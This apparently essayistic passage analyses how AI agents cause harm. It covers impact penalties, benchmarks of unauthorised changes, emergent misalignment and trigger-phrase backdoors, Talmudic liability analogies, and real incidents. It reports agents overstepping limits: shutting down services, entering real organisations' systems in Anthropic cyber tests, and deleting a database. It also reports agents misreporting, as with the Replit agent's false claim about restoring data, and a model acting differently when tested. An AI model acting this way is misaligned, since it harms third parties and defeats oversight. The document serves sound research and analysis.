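where *R* is the ordinary reward, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state, and the weight *λ* determines how much this matters. Researchers call the comparison state a baseline, but it has nothing to do with how the agent normally behaves. It is usually the world as it was at the start, or as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

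#### Two measures of change

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by the states that the agent can no longer reach. In the simplest version of this measure, a state has *reachability* 1 if the agent can still get to it and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, relative to the comparison state.

A robot starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three cells. Its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands in the cell between them. Going through the vase's cell takes two steps and breaks the vase, while going around by the bottom row takes four. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step loses 1, so the short route is worth 8 and the long one 6. The robot therefore takes the short route unless there is a penalty for breaking the vase.

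While the vase is intact, the robot can be in any of the five cells that don't contain it. Once the vase is broken, the robot can be in any of the six cells. That makes 11 states, all reachable from the start. After breaking the vase, the robot can never return to the five states in which the vase is intact, so *d* is 5/11. With *λ* at 11 and the penalty applied once at the end, the short route is worth 8 − 5 = 3. The long route has no penalty and is still worth 6, so the robot goes around the vase. Any *λ* above 4.4 would give the same result.

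*Attainable utility preservation*, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, measures change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, the agent compares the best value it could achieve after a proposed act, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), with the best it could achieve after doing nothing, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀). The penalty adds up the differences:

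*d* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for an intact vase and another gives a reward of 1 for a broken one. Breaking the vase lowers the first goal's value from 1 to 0 and leaves the second goal's value at 1, so *d* is 1.

The auxiliary goals need not relate to what people care about. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in simple gridworlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their tasks. Turner reasons that designers will probably get the reward wrong and want to correct it later, and that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will often still be able to pursue the right one.

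The measures differ in how they treat an agent that becomes more capable. If the storage agent got deletion rights on every drive in the firm, relative reachability would not penalize it, because it would lose no options. Attainable utility preservation would penalize it, because that measure counts gains as well as losses. Attainable utility preservation is therefore relevant to instrumental goals as well as to side effects.

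#### Where the penalties fail

Many of the known problems with penalizing side effects come from the choice of comparison state. If the penalty compares the world with how it was at the start, a robot has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as eating their lunch. Comparing the world with one in which the robot had done nothing avoids this, but can lead to *offsetting*, where the robot undoes its own work to reduce the penalty. Suppose a robot gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

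The "stepwise" method compares acting now with doing nothing now at every step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But the robot also has less reason to clean up after itself. If it leaves a tap running, the flood soon becomes part of what would happen if it did nothing. The penalty therefore has to account for the future flood when the robot turns the tap on.

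The measures of change have gaps too. Simple reachability treats all states alike, so it penalises breaking a cheap vase as much as breaking a priceless one. It also gives no penalty for damage that repairs itself. The slow database would recover once the scan finished, so every state would still be reachable, even though people had lost an afternoon.

The weight is difficult to set because the agent ignores the penalty if the weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system is running, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the *Q*-values with other scoring functions, which should help with systems too complex to calculate *Q*-values for.

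Impact penalties apply to damage whether it is a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, but they work better on side effects. The robot could avoid breaking the vase by taking two extra steps, because its goal did not depend on breaking it. When an agent can reach its goal only by doing the damage, a penalty large enough to prevent the damage also makes the agent abandon the task.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

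Recent studies have counted unrequested changes by language-model agents working with files, email and calendars. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. A program compared the list with what the agent had changed. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about it.

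Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two emails matched the description. Agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they went ahead in 38.8% of runs. On the clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Every task contained a trap, so the rate in everyday work could be lower. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both models completed most of the tasks.

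The software around a model can matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests of coding agents on 500 harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond what the user had authorised in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. In 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, removing an explicit statement of what the user had consented to raised the model's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

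*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Four leading models completed 95.1% of 150 coding tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they both completed the task and did a specified harm. Chen and colleagues built the tasks by rewording ordinary requests, up to five times, until a weaker agent completed the task and did the harm, and then kept the best examples. The result therefore shows that stronger models often do harm on tasks where a weaker one did, not that agents do harm in more than half of ordinary jobs.

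#### Unrequested changes are not all side effects

These studies check whether the user authorised a change, not whether it helped the agent. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent empties the source file after copying it. Chen and colleagues call this a destructive side effect, but emptying the file helped the agent meet the user's requirement, because it stopped the next run from adding the same contents again.

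*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which damage removes an obstacle. It gives agents tasks that need a resource, such as graphics memory or a meeting room, that another task is already using. It includes a case only if the new task succeeds when the resource is free, runs into trouble when it is occupied, and succeeds again after its release. This nearly builds the counterfactual test into the experiment. Across 17 models and 268 cases, agents completed their own task and made the existing one fail in 44.5% of runs. In one case, GPT-5.5 shut down a live service to free a graphics card, started its own training job, and reported only that training was running.

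Other cases depend on how the agent understood the task. *ClawsBench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 creating more than 23 permanent Gmail filters when a user wanted a one-time clean-up.

| What the agent did | Did the damage help with its goal? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied a source file so that a script could run twice | Yes | Goal pursuit |
| Shut down a service to free a graphics card | Yes | Goal pursuit |
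| Set up permanent filters that later hide wanted email | No, if the goal was a tidy inbox | Side effect |
| Commented on an internal ticket while replying to a customer | Not with the reply, but perhaps with a wider goal of resolving the outage | Unclear without knowing the goal |

A rate of unrequested changes is therefore weak evidence of how common side effects are. To find out, researchers could repeat the harmful runs using Ward and colleagues' experiment. For example, they could have someone else comment on the ticket first and see whether the agent still comments.

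### Harms that appear only in aggregate

Some side effects come from many acts that would each be harmless alone. Suppose ten agents share a server that slows down whenever four or more of them scan at once. If all ten scan, the slowdown is a side effect for each of them, because none gains anything from it. But the server would be just as slow if any one of them held back.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure an agent's *blameworthiness* for an outcome by how much more likely its act made that outcome, with a reduction if the alternative would have been burdensome. Suppose a server slows down when at least four of ten agents are scanning. Without that reduction, an agent's blameworthiness for scanning is the probability it assigns to exactly three of the other nine scanning, because only then does its own scan cause the slowdown. If it expects each of the others to scan independently with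 a probability of 0.3, this is about 27%. If it expects a probability of 0.9, this is about 0.006%. In the second case, the agent is almost blameless by this measure, even though the server is nearly certain to slow down.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, and call it "somewhat disconcerting" that each might bear much less than an equal share of the blame. Treated as one agent, the fishermen are almost fully blameworthy, because together they could have fished less. To divide the blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest an earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other people who would have to act differently before one person's choice made a difference. On the server, six other agents would have to stop, so each agent's responsibility is 1/7. The total for all ten agents is 10/7, which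 is more than one, so these numbers cannot be used directly as shares of a bill.

If one firm runs all ten agents, it can schedule the scans, and treating the agents as a group means holding the firm responsible. If ten firms run one each, nobody may know how many others are scanning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to several agents, but assumes they all know the structure of the game. If the ten agents use the same model, its developer may be the only party able to change how all of them behave.

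Impact penalties do not solve this problem if each agent calculates its own. If ten agents scan the same server, it is slow whether or not any one of them scans, so an agent that compares scanning with doing nothing finds almost no difference. Someone has to measure the combined effect and set a limit for the whole group.

Victims may also struggle to hold anyone accountable for such harms. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors. Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. In one such case, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Each search ranking was routine, and no single one would have driven away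 a site's readers. The study attributes the gap in disclosure to the fact that social system harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account.

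## Harm from abnormal behaviour, and when a record makes it expected

The storage agent deleted a folder of contracts after months of uneventful work. Someone can call that abnormal only by saying what normal behaviour would have been. People know roughly what to expect from an ox because they have watched oxen for thousands of years, but an AI model may be only a few weeks old, and its developer may replace it before anyone has learned how it usually behaves.

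### Four baselines

The first candidate is a developer's published specification of how its model should behave. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites OpenAI's Model Spec as a statement of how the company intends ChatGPT to act. Like the South African test for dogs, such a specification sets a standard of good behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what the model will do.

The training and test record is a better guide if the tests resemble the work people later give the model. One can also compare the model with others of the same generation, much as courts compare a horse with other horses. But there are only a few leading models at any time, and developers train them in similar ways, so they may all share a fault.

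The last baseline is how the same model behaves in the same circumstances. Unlike the owner of an ox, an engineer can test this by restoring the files, repeating the instruction and running the agent a hundred times.

These baselines can give different results for the same act. Suppose the folder was called "contracts_old", the disk was nearly full, and investigators found the following.

| Baseline | Finding | Was the deletion normal? |
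|---|---|---|
| Published specification | The agent must not delete files outside its task | No |
| Test record | It deleted unrelated files in 2 of 10,000 runs | No, although it had happened before |
| Other models of the same generation | They deleted the folder in 3 of 100 reruns | No |
| Same model, same circumstances | It deleted the folder in 70 of 100 reruns | Yes |

The reruns change the explanation. The deletion looked like a freak event, but this model usually deletes folders marked "old" when space runs short.

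Any act would count as normal if the circumstances were described in enough detail. Language models generate text partly at random, and if the engineer also reproduced the random numbers, the agent might delete the folder every time. English judges had a similar problem with the "particular circumstances" in which horses bolt. One way to limit the problem is to count only circumstances that somebody could have noticed beforehand, such as the full disk and the folder's name.

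### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated runs can also measure how consistent a model's failures are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the error in the model's average behaviour, and *variance* is how much individual runs differ from that average. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails the same way every time, and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

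For programming tasks, the researchers scored each test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If *p* is the share of runs that pass a test, the test adds (1 − *p*)² to the squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. The totals are averages over all the tests. Suppose agents A and B each face four tests. Agent A always passes three and always fails the fourth, while agent B passes each test in 75% of runs.

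| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

Agents A and B each fail a quarter of the time. Someone who knows agent A's record can avoid using it for the one thing it gets wrong, but nobody can tell from agent B's record which test it will fail next.

Error-incoherence measures how irregular a failure is, not what caused it. On a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the pass rate. An agent that deletes the contracts in 1% of runs therefore scores 99%, whether it confused two file names or worked out that deleting the contracts would help with its task. High variance is evidence that a harm was abnormal for the model in those circumstances, but the harm could still have served a goal.

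#### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have explained this result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

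Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Increasing the models' size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the larger models had apparently learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

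Averaging *E* answers to the same question reduces the variance to about 1/*E* of its original level and leaves the bias unchanged. This is useful for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a folder.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, harm from abnormal behaviour could become more common than harm from goal pursuit. But they tested 2025 models on tasks with clear targets and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, bias, or consistent error, could dominate as models improve. Højmark and colleagues found a growing preference for the grader in o3, which looks like this kind of bias.

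### Emergent misalignment

A model's normal behaviour can also change in ways its trainers did not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without saying it was insecure. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selection of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

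The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. In another version, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model trained on these examples misbehaved on other subjects too, but only when the phrase was present.

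The original GPT-4o gave clean answers, which suggests that this behaviour is a deviation from the model's character rather than something already there that the training revealed. But examples of bad code do not teach a model to talk about enslaving people, so it must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern of internal activity, associated with a toxic character, that strongly controlled the effect. The researchers also restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

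It seems best to separate the ability to behave badly from the tendency to do so. The original model could already produce a badly behaved character, but it rarely if ever did so unprompted, and the ability alone does not make bad behaviour expected. After the extra training, bad answers were normal for the new model, and a firm that tested it would find them quickly. A firm that relied on the original model's test record would be surprised, and so might one that tested the trigger-phrase version without knowing the phrase.

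### How an ox becomes forewarned

The rabbis had detailed rules about when past behaviour should change what an owner expects. They needed these rules mainly for goring because, according to Sefaria's *Laws of Damages from Animals*, animals count as forewarned for eating and trampling from the start. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mishpatim*, an essay on the goring ox, explains that the owner is not personally punished for a first fatal attack because he could not have expected it.

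In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23*, Rabbi Yehuda says that an ox becomes forewarned when witnesses testify that it gored on three different days. Rabbi Meir requires three gorings, even if they all happen on one day. Abaye and Rava also disagree about when full payment starts, though both rely on the verse about an ox that gored "from yesterday and the day before yesterday". Abaye counts three earlier days in the verse, so the owner first pays in full for the fourth goring. Rava counts only two, so the owner first pays in full for the third.

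Rabbi Meir argues that if gorings far apart make an owner liable, gorings close together should do so all the more. His opponents cite a ritual purity rule under which a woman's abnormal bleeding on three consecutive days makes her impure, but three episodes on one day do not. Rabbi Meir answers that this rule comes from the specific wording of a verse and does not apply to oxen. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24* nevertheless records a ruling in favour of Rabbi Yehuda. On Maimonides' version of the rule, an ox remains innocuous even after a hundred attacks in one day.

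Incidents on separate days can be better evidence of a lasting tendency than many incidents on one day. An ox might behave terribly for one day because it is ill or frightened. Likewise, a faulty update might make a model delete a thousand folders in an hour. Three deletions at three unconnected firms could be stronger evidence that the model has a lasting tendency to delete folders.

#### Is the record about the ox or its owner?

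Witnesses must testify before both the court and the owner. The Gemara asks whether their testimony is meant to establish what the ox is like or to warn the owner. The difference matters if three pairs of witnesses come to court on the same day to describe gorings on three earlier days. If the testimony is meant to establish what the ox is like, the ox is now forewarned. If it is meant to warn the owner, he can object that he has only just heard of the gorings.

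The Gemara cites a text suggesting that the testimony is about the ox, then debates whether the text proves this. Maimonides leaves the case in doubt. Ravina adds a case in which the witnesses recognise the owner but can't identify the animal. They can still warn him that he has a goring ox among his cattle, and he must then guard the whole herd.

Both purposes matter for AI models. A developer may have thorough evidence that its model deletes unrelated files, while a firm using the model has never seen that evidence. The model's record then makes the deletions expected, even though the firm doesn't expect them. Ravina's herd resembles a case in which a developer knows that one of several model versions caused a failure but kept no log of which one. The developer then has reason to take precautions with all of them.

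Sometimes a record must form before the worst harm happens. An ox that kills a person is put to death even for a first attack, so it seems it could never acquire a record of killing. Yeshivat Har Etzion reports Rav Ashi's answer that the ox might have gored three people who have not yet died of their wounds. A developer that withdraws a model after its first disaster would also have to learn from less serious incidents.

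### How far a record reaches

An ox can be dangerous in some situations and safe in others. Under the Mishna in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37*, it can be forewarned for its own species but not for others, for people but not for animals, for small animals but not for large ones, or for Sabbaths but not for weekdays. In the last case, the owner pays full damages for a goring on a Sabbath but only half for one on a weekday.

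The patterns can be narrower still. An ox that gores every second ox it meets can become forewarned for alternate oxen. Another can become forewarned for attacks that follow the sound of a ram's horn, like the model with the trigger phrase. Maimonides' *Hilchot Nizkei Mamon Chapter 7* also considers an ox that is forewarned for its right horn but not its left.

Rav Zevid and Rav Pappa disagree about whether an ox that gores other oxen is forewarned for species it has not yet had a chance to gore. Their dispute depends on whether the Mishna says "and is not forewarned" or just "is not forewarned". Rav Zevid reads it as describing an ox that has proved itself safe with other species. Without that proof, he holds, an ox that gores other oxen is forewarned for all animals. Rav Pappa presumes that the ox is innocuous towards other species until it gores them. However, an ox does not need a separate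 record for each species, because one that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel becomes forewarned for all three.

Suppose the storage agent has deleted contracts at three firms and then deletes payroll records at a fourth. Rav Zevid's approach would treat the payroll deletion as expected unless tests had shown that payroll records were safe, while Rav Pappa's would treat it as new. Rav Zevid's presumption seems better suited to AI models, because developers can easily test new cases and the firms using the models usually can't see why the first deletions happened. But it would be unreasonable to extend the presumption from deleting files to, say, insulting customers. The boundaries are unclear in the Gemara too. If an ox gores three oxen and then a donkey and a camel, the Gemara leaves open whether the third ox belongs with the first two or with the other species.

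#### Provoked failures

Developers often pay testers to make a model misbehave. The closest Talmudic case is the stadium ox, which people train to fight. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 39*, such an ox is not put to death for killing a person, because the verse is about an ox that gores, not one that others cause to gore. Maimonides adds that oxen trained to fight each other do not become forewarned towards each other.

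This is a good reason not to treat every failure under pressure as evidence of how a model normally behaves, but such failures do show what it does when provoked. The Gemara asks whether a man is liable when someone else incites his dog to bite a third person. The owner could say that he did nothing to the dog, and the victim could reply that the owner knew it responded to incitement and should not have kept it. The victim's argument is stronger for an agent that reads web pages, because its users should expect strangers to plant instructions there.

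### How an ox loses its record

Rabbi Yehuda holds that a forewarned ox becomes innocuous again after it refrains from goring for three days. Rabbi Meir holds that it becomes innocuous again only when children can play with it without being gored. The ruling follows Rabbi Meir on this question, although it follows Rabbi Yehuda on how an ox becomes forewarned. An ox forewarned only for Sabbaths does not become innocuous again just by refraining from goring on weekdays.

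The children's test has an advantage over waiting, since an ox might go three days without goring only because it was alone in a barn. An agent may likewise have stopped deleting folders only because the disks are no longer full. To clear the agent's record, the developer would have to recreate the conditions in which it used to fail. But unlike an ox, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as GPT-5.5 did in one of Højmark and colleagues' examples.

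According to Abaye, an ox that gores while children are petting it has failed to regain its innocuous status, but its owner might not have to pay for that goring, since the children provoked it. This distinction would be useful for test reports, because a test can be evidence about future behaviour even if nobody is liable for what happened during it.

#### A change of owner

Maimonides rules that a forewarned ox becomes innocuous again when its owner sells it or gives it away, but not when he lends it or leaves it with a guard. The sages disputed whether a change of custody has this effect. In one case, an orphan's ox becomes forewarned while a court-appointed steward is looking after it. Rabbi Meir rules that the ox becomes innocuous again when the child grows up and takes charge of it, while Rabbi Yosei rules that it remains forewarned.

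Hadran's *Bava Kamma 40* describes two further cases. In the first, someone borrows an ox he believes is innocuous, but it is forewarned. He and the owner each pay half the damage. The Gemara objects on his behalf, "I borrowed an ox; I did not borrow a lion." Rav replies that the borrower knew the ox gored, though not that it was forewarned. In the second case, the ox becomes forewarned while the borrower has it and gores again after he returns it. The owner pays only half the damage, and the borrower pays nothing.

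The two rulings seem to conflict, since the record survives the move in one case but not in the other. Rabba thinks a change of custody makes no difference to the record, but a borrower cannot make someone else's ox forewarned. Rav Pappa thinks a change of custody does reset the record, but a loan does not count as a change of custody, because the ox has its owner's name on it wherever it goes.

A firm that pays to use a developer's model is more like a borrower than a buyer. Under *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9*, borrowers, renters and guards take the owner's place and pay half or full damages, depending on the ox's record. By Rav Pappa's reasoning, the model's record would pass from the developer to each new customer. Rabba's reasoning would protect the developer if a customer's reckless settings had caused the failures.

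Clearing the record after a sale is harder to justify for an AI model than for an ox. A new owner might handle the ox better, but a sale doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set by training. The buyer may not know about earlier failures, but the law could require the seller to disclose them.

### Notice without three gorings

The "one free bite" rule in English common law is more flexible than the Talmud's three-goring rule, because it does not matter how the keeper learned of his animal's dangerous tendency. If a tester emails a firm that its agent wiped an unrelated folder in a trial, the firm knows of the tendency, even though no customer has lost anything. The Talmudic rule would require two more such incidents before treating the firm as forewarned.

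Test reports can therefore remove the free bite. But a rule based on actual knowledge favours firms that do not read the reports or do no testing. A rule based on what a firm had reason to know, as in the American Restatement, reduces that advantage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further and proposes strict criminal liability for users over "common knowledge risks", which would apply even if the particular agent had no record.

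The wording of a report also matters. A firm can do little with the warning that "the model may occasionally take destructive actions", which applies to nearly any agent. If the firm learns from a report that the model deletes folders marked "old" when a disk is nearly full, it knows what to guard. But if vague warnings never counted as notice, developers would have a reason to keep their reports vague.

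### Which unit carries the record?

An AI agent is much harder to identify than an ox, which has one body that witnesses can recognise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example in which a user in 2030 lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the contractor's network.

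Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. One is linking an AI's actions to a responsible human, and the other is telling AI agents apart as agents with their own stable goals. A record of behaviour has to track a unit whose past is a good guide to its future, and this may not be the unit that either task identifies.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. Keeping a separate record for each instance is usually a poor choice, because an instance may disappear when its job ends and the next copy will have the same weights. If every instance started as innocuous, a developer's million copies could cause two million harms before any counted as expected. An instance that has been working for months may still deserve its own record, since its accumulated notes could have given it habits that other copies lack.

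A *model version* has a fixed set of weights, so a failure at one firm is evidence about what the same version might do at another. But Qu and colleagues' comparison of coding tools showed that the software around the model also matters, so a single failure rate for the model could mislead the users of every tool.

A *deployed product* combines the model with instructions, tools and permissions, so its record should predict behaviour better than the model's record alone. But products change constantly, and if every change started a new record, a firm could clear a bad record by rewriting one sentence of the instructions.

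A failure could go on the version's record and count as notice to every firm that uses that version, though a firm could show through tests that its own product avoids the problem. After an update, the new version would keep the old record until it passed tests in the circumstances where the previous version had failed. This applies Rav Zevid's presumption to versions instead of species. An update can also introduce new faults, so a clean record should not carry over as easily as a record of failure.

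Arbel and colleagues prefer a new unit, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold property, and a digital certificate would identify each of its official actions. The company could outlast the AI instances that run it, which would help victims find someone to sue. But it could also replace its models, so its record would be better evidence of how well it manages its agents than of how any particular model tends to behave.

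### Rare failures at scale

Whether a failure is surprising also depends on how many copies someone is responsible for. Suppose a model wipes an unrelated folder once in every 100,000 tasks, and customers give it 2 million tasks a day. The expected number of wiped folders is

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 a day.

If the failures are independent, there will be between 11 and 29 of them on most days. A customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year would expect to lose a folder once in a century. The same deletion by the same model is therefore abnormal to that customer and routine to the developer. The deletions would meet Rabbi Meir's test of three gorings in less than four hours on average, and they would almost certainly meet Rabbi Yehuda's test of gorings on three days by the end of the third day.

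Tests before release can easily miss such a failure. A developer who does 10,000 test runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no wiped folders, and would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if 10,000 runs show no failures, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 600 wiped folders a day.

The daily count is less predictable if the failures share a cause. Since the copies have the same weights, a popular program that starts naming its folders "old" could raise the number of deletions from 20 a day to several thousand in one afternoon, without any change to the model.

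## Sorting real AI incidents by source

The storage agent case is easy to sort because we know the agent's goal. After a real incident, people have to infer the goal from the surviving evidence, which is sometimes not enough.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents, and a longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth. All four happened during security tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they entered the systems of real organisations. Nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

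Anthropic concluded in September that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and they had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the assigned task.

#### Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository so that the fictional company would install it. Instead, it was installed by fifteen real systems, which apparently all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One system leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database.

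The harms in this incident came from two sources. The infection of the 15 systems was a side effect, since Mythos 5 had just as much reason to publish the package whether or not any outsider installed it. Entering the database was goal pursuit, because the model needed access to continue its search for the hidden data.

The whole episode could also count as abnormal behaviour. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. The behaviour was therefore abnormal for a Claude model but typical of Mythos 5. The rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The UK AI Security Institute had separately tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting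 incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

#### Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data on its assigned target, but it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Its task was to find the name of a particular user, so downloading the records served its goal. The deletion is harder to classify, because removing an account doesn't reveal a name.

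Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. To find out what influenced the model's behaviour, Anthropic edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there.

| What Anthropic added | How often Opus 4.7 still accessed the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
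| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while signs that the model lacked permission made a large one. The strongest rival explanation is therefore that Opus 4.7 mistakenly believed it had permission. But it could have made that mistake and still been pursuing a goal.

#### An unreleased research model

The third model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched more widely, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

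In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the model had stopped, since it was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. The break-in was goal pursuit, and the decision to stop was the only part that might count as abnormal.

Anthropic also tried giving the model permission to end a broken test without penalty. Every time, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target, which suggests it had been entering other systems only to finish the task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's system.

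### Cases with less evidence

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had panicked after a query came back empty. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

The deletion was abnormal judged against Lemkin's instructions, but it might also have had another source. If the agent was trying to repair a database that looked empty, wiping it could have been a step in the repair or an unwanted result of a repair command. We can't tell whether the deletion served a goal, because the only direct evidence is the explanation the agent gave afterwards to an angry user, and the agent was wrong about the backup in the same conversation.

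In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, chat access and computers, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make the agents fail. One agent was trying to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

This incident is best classified as goal pursuit, since the agent disabled the client to put the secret out of reach. The plan was poor, but a harm can count as goal pursuit even if it turns out to be useless, as long as the system caused it in order to reach its goal. The strongest alternative is a side effect, because the agent only needed to remove one email and losing the rest did nothing to further its goal. When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only its observable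 behaviour and what it reported about itself.

#### A chatbot working as designed

Some systems do harm without malfunctioning. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss one such case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. A fourteen-year-old boy talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months before he died by suicide. The researchers attribute the harm mainly to overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. They also point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.

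The boy's death was a side effect, because it served no goal the chatbot might have had. His dependence on the chatbot is harder to classify. If the company trained the chatbot to keep people talking, his dependence would have served that goal and would count as harm from goal pursuit. If the chatbot was only imitating a character, the dependence was a side effect too.

A simpler example is Google's change to its search rankings, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. The lost traffic was a side effect unless Google meant the change to take readers away from those sites.

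#### What would settle the doubtful cases

The table lists an experiment or a record that could help with each doubtful classification.

| Harm | Best classification | Strongest rival | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 enters a security firm's database | Goal pursuit, and abnormal for a Claude model | Abnormal only | Give the model the hidden data and see whether it still enters |
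| Opus 4.7 deletes a user's account | Unknown | Goal pursuit, if it was part of the search | The model's reasoning just before the deletion |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Abnormal; any link to a goal unknown | Side effect of a repair | Repeat the run with a query that returns data |
| An agent disables its email | Goal pursuit | Side effect | Give it a tool that deletes single emails |
| A boy becomes dependent on a chatbot | Side effect | Goal pursuit | Company records of what training rewarded |

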